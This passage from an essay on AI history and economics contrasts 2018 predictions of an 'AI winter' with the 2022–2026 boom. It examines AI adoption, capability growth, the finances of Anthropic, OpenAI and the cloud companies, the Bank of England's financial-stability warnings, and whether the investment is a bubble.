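A few months later, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski went further in *AI winter is well on its way* (2018). He pointed out that networks had grown perhaps a thousandfold since AlexNet without becoming a thousand times more capable, and that image recognition had stopped improving much after the first tenfold increase in computing. Some of his other evidence was weak, such as a fall in how often Andrew Ng posted on Twitter.

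Piekniewski was right that returns diminish. By Kaplan's law, a thousand times as much computing cuts the loss by only 29 percent. But ImageNet was a poor measure of further progress, because by 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on it than a trained person. Piekniewski also argued that more computing was of little use without far more data, which Hoffmann's group later partly confirmed. He thought that so much data existed only in simulated games, but he overlooked ordinary text, which needs no labels because a network can learn from it by predicting the next word.

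Even people inside the field had doubts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that deep learning did not seem well suited to many of the remaining problems, and compared researchers to "the dog who caught the car". Mind Matters (2019), a website that had been warning of hype, went further than he had and took the comparison as an admission that the end was near. In the same article, Bengio complained that a system trained on one video game could not play another, which was a fair description of 2019, but GPT-3 appeared five months later. *AI Winter Sets In* judged the situation better. It saw little sign of a winter because AI was already earning significant revenue, although its publisher was a company Ng had founded to teach deep learning.

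The most specific warning was about driverless cars. Marcus wrote that if they disappointed, the whole field could face "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Tesla's Elon Musk had forecast full autonomy for 2018, while General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

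All three companies missed their dates, so the sceptics were right about the cars. According to Stanford HAI, driverless taxis have since been deployed at mass scale, with promising early safety records. They arrived years later than promised, and mostly from other companies. The wider downturn did not happen. Speech, translation and advertising were already making money, and investors who lost patience with cars could turn to language models. Ford gave up on Argo AI, its driverless-car partner, in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

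## 2022 to December 2026: how durable the present wave is

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $10 billion. Most of this money comes from the chatbot ChatGPT and other products built on the same kind of language model.

The present wave could last in the sense that neural networks stay in use, that they keep improving, or that investors get their money back. People could keep using neural networks after they stop improving, and investors could lose heavily even while the networks improve. The evidence for continued use is very strong and capabilities are still growing fast, but it is much harder to judge whether the investment will pay off.

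### Everyday use

DARPA's panels looked for neural networks that customers were using in 1988 and found four, the most successful with a single unit. More than a billion people now use AI. In October 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said that the Gemini app alone had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

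Counts of users can include people who rarely open the app, so payments are better evidence. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that consumer subscriptions made up about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. First-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion, so subscriptions brought in about $1.1 billion a month. About 57 million people would pay that much for the most popular plan, at $20 a month each.

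Some of the work is also easy for outsiders to check. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month of 2026, around 20 times its normal rate, after AI models began searching its code for weaknesses. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* lists this among several cases.

Competition is making the technology cheaper. In July OpenAI cut the price of one model by 20 percent and another by 80 percent. Price cuts and discounts cost its rival Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Falling prices hurt the companies' investors but give customers another reason to keep using the products.

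Banks still used neural networks to read cheques and detect fraud after the second wave ended. The networks now have far more uses, and people seem unlikely to stop using them unless a better technology appears.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, an independent research organisation, measures progress by the length of the software tasks AI can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best models could complete tasks of a few seconds in 2020, several hours in 2025, and 16 hours, or two working days, by mid-2026.

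The pace has also increased. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly threefold growth a year. By early 2026 it put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. Laboratories have released stronger models since then.

A model that fails half the time on a two-day task still needs somebody to check its work, but the check may be quick, and the model's attempt is quick too. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering problem (working out how a program functions without its source code) in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

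The mathematical results of 2026 are stronger evidence than test scores because the problems were unsolved, so no model could have seen the answers in training. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

That month Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

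determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The formulas for the determinant and the permanent look almost the same, and for a 20-by-20 table each has about 2.4 billion billion terms. But the determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify both proofs, so readers do not have to trust the companies' publicity.

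Few other kinds of work have anything like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A company that asks a model for a marketing plan may not find out for months whether the plan was good. Models are also harder to train on tasks without clear right answers. They may therefore have improved less at other kinds of work than their progress in mathematics and programming suggests.

Future progress also depends on money, because the scaling laws imply that steady gains require fast-growing budgets. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would still find better methods, but progress would probably slow.

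### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, published its accounts before a planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, resulting in an operating loss of $567 million.

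The operating loss is small relative to revenue, and Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive computing bought at short notice. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

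OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, of $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter, even though the loss grew. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives its total spending for 2025. According to 张, OpenAI does not forecast breaking even before 2029 or 2030.

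These OpenAI figures come from documents that journalists saw or heard about, whereas Anthropic's come from a securities filing, where false statements carry legal penalties. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so the revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks.

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn.

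| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Future commitments | Commitments in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $895 billion | 13 |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | About $665 billion | 17 |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion | $1,080 billion | 2 |

The last column assumes revenue stays at its third-quarter level. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) takes Alphabet's commitments from its quarterly filing, and they extend past 2031. The OpenAI figure covers computing up to 2030 that the company can't cancel. Anthropic's stated total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

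Anthropic and OpenAI can keep these promises only if revenue continues to grow quickly. This is possible, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But its quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, and no company can grow at even the lower rate for long. At 47 percent a quarter, its revenue would multiply by 22 in two years, to about $370 billion a quarter.

### The cloud companies

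A few much larger companies, which build data centres and rent out computing, do most of the physical construction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital spending of the four biggest, which is their spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. It totalled over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 percent in a year. The companies' spending plans for all of 2026 have also grown.

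| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals include some spending that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

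Google's cloud business shows how profitable the demand can be. Pichai (2026) announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that its second-quarter revenue was 82 percent higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter, revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and operating income tripled to $11.1 billion.

Alphabet is spending more cash than its businesses generate. In the third quarter they generated $42.3 billion and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, which left free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year.

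Investors reacted differently to the companies' results. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Amazon's fell about 7 percent, while Microsoft's rose about 4 percent after revenue at Azure, its cloud service, grew 48 percent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) takes Microsoft's strong cash flow as evidence that its AI spending was paying off, while some of its rivals had to rely more on outside money.

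### DARPA's programme in today's money

The US consumer price index is about 2.8 times its 1988 level, so the $33 million that DARPA approved for neural networks that year is worth about $92 million today, and the $390 million in the original proposal about $1.1 billion.

Anthropic's revenue averaged $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Half a day of that revenue would have paid for DARPA's exploratory programme, and six days would have paid for the eight-year programme that DARPA declined to approve in full. The four cloud companies' capital spending would have covered the eight-year programme in about 11 hours.

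Comparing two companies' revenue is fairer than comparing a research grant with a company's sales. HNC, the maker of the Falcon fraud detector, had total revenue of $178.6 million in 1998, or about $360 million in today's money, which Anthropic takes in every two days.

### Bonds, special companies and circular deals

Until 2025 the big technology companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses produced. Since then, they have increasingly relied on outside financing. The five largest spenders (Oracle and the four companies above) will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

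Bonds are easy to see in a company's accounts, but other arrangements are not. Typically, a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, borrows money to build a data centre. A technology company agrees to rent the building for many years and may also guarantee part of the debt. The debt belongs to the separate company and may not appear on the technology company's balance sheet. But the technology company still owes the rent, and may have to honour the guarantee if the data centre loses its value. The Bank estimates that the five companies' debts and commitments of this kind together exceed $4 trillion.

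"Circular" deals also cause confusion. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money renting the company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was circular in this way, because OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud.

Such a deal can be sensible, because the laboratory gets computing it could not otherwise afford and the cloud company gets a share in any success. The circular flow of money no longer matters if the laboratory later earns enough from customers to pay its own bills. If it does not, the cloud company loses a customer and its investment at the same time. Outsiders may also have mistaken the early sales for independent evidence of demand.

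The length of the loans is a further risk. Much of the debt so far runs for more than ten years and has paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them. A building can become outdated before its loan ends if it can't supply enough power or cooling for newer chips. Chips age faster than buildings, and the investment bank JP Morgan estimates that companies may need over $2 trillion to buy them in the next five years.

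### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is mainly concerned that these deals tie together companies, lenders and investors who may not know how exposed they are, so trouble in one place is more likely to spread.

Market expectations can change quickly. In the week before the report appeared, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite share index lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank found that hedge funds had made recent price swings worse by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited.

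In July the Bank had estimated what a crash might do to Britain. It assumed that US share prices would fall by 45 percent over six quarters and that companies would pay an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest on their debts. British output would then fall by 2.2 percent, a serious recession, but British banks had already passed tests based on worse conditions. The Bank was warning about a growing risk and did not predict a crash.

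### The case that it is a bubble

An investment bubble is a period in which people pay much more for assets than future earnings can justify. *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, describes a simple way to look for one. Cahn took Nvidia's annual sales and doubled them, because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the total again, because the companies that rent computing power from the data centres need to make a profit too. The result was the revenue that customers would eventually have to provide to justify a year's worth of chips.

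The four cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. This already includes the buildings, so only the second doubling applies, and customers would have to pay about $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment, or almost $300 billion a year if it lasts five years. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion.

That covers only the equipment bought in one year. If the companies spent the same amount every year, the required revenue would rise to $1.5 trillion a year by the fifth year, nearly 14 times what the two laboratories earn now. Analysts expect spending to rise further. According to the Bank, their forecast of the five largest companies' spending in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion in about half a year.

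The calculation overstates the gap in some ways. It counts all capital spending as AI spending, and it leaves out what Google, Microsoft, Meta and many smaller companies earn from AI. Even if correcting for this halved the gap, revenue would have to grow about sevenfold.

Current profits are also a poor guide, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion of such costs from its profits. If everything it buys lasts six years and it keeps spending at this rate, the quarterly deduction will eventually reach $51.4 billion. Its operating income before these deductions was about $49 billion, so without growth they would eliminate its operating profit.

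The Bank also points out that share prices rest on several assumptions that could fail together: companies will finish the data centres, investors will keep providing money, and customers will adopt AI quickly. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. Many people's savings could therefore be affected if any of these assumptions fails.

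### The case that it is not

One argument against a bubble is that cloud companies report more demand than they can meet, whereas overbuilding normally leaves companies with capacity they can't sell. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

Hood has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's accounts support the claim from the customer's side. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice costs significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. If data centres were half empty, their owners would be offering last-minute discounts. The Bank also notes that older chips are still in demand, which suggests that equipment may stay valuable longer than pessimists assume.

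The demand could still be partly artificial if laboratories are paying for computing with investors' money rather than customers'. This fairly describes OpenAI, which spends twice its revenue. It does not describe Anthropic, whose adjusted operating profit was 15 percent of revenue. That profit excludes pay in shares, which is a real cost to the owners, but customers' payments cover almost all of Anthropic's expenses even with that pay included.

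Most of the borrowers can also afford their debts for now. Most of the five large companies have low debt and high credit ratings, and all five had big businesses before the AI boom. Investors have bought the new bonds without demanding much higher interest.

Both arguments may be right, but about different companies. Demand for AI is growing quickly, and Microsoft and Google already make money from it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have placed orders that only make sense if their revenue grows several-fold, and they are competing for many of the same customers while cutting prices. At least one big borrower could plausibly be unable to pay for everything it has ordered.

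### What a crash would leave behind

The telecoms crash of the early 2000s shows how investors can lose almost everything while the technology stays in use. Global Crossing, founded in 1997, borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables under the oceans and across the continents. Its managers were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many other companies had the same idea and prices for carrying data collapsed. In January 2002 Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy with $12.4 billion in debts.

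The shareholders lost their money and the lenders lost most of theirs, but the cables kept carrying data. In December 2003 a Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. Another network company, Level 3, bought the business in 2011.

Bankruptcy has this effect because it cancels old debts without destroying what they paid for. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion, costs $500 million a year to run and brings in $1.2 billion a year. That leaves $700 million a year, which is too little to repay $10 billion over ten years even without interest. But a new owner who buys it out of bankruptcy for $3 billion can recover that sum in just over four years. The new owner can also afford to charge less than the old one, so a crash may make the technology cheaper to use.

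Optical fibre can last for decades, so Global Crossing's new owners had plenty of time to find customers. A buyer of AI data centres could have less time, because the chips may be worth using for only five or six years before they have to be replaced. The buildings and their power connections would last longer.

Trained models don't wear out, because a model is a file of weights that anyone with permission can copy. Developers of open-weight models have already published theirs, and people who have downloaded them could keep using them even if the developer went bankrupt. The Bank expects some of these models to be cheaper to run than those companies keep private. A hospital, a bank or a software company could therefore continue to use today's AI after a crash, on second-hand chips if necessary. Finding someone willing to pay for training a larger model would be much harder.
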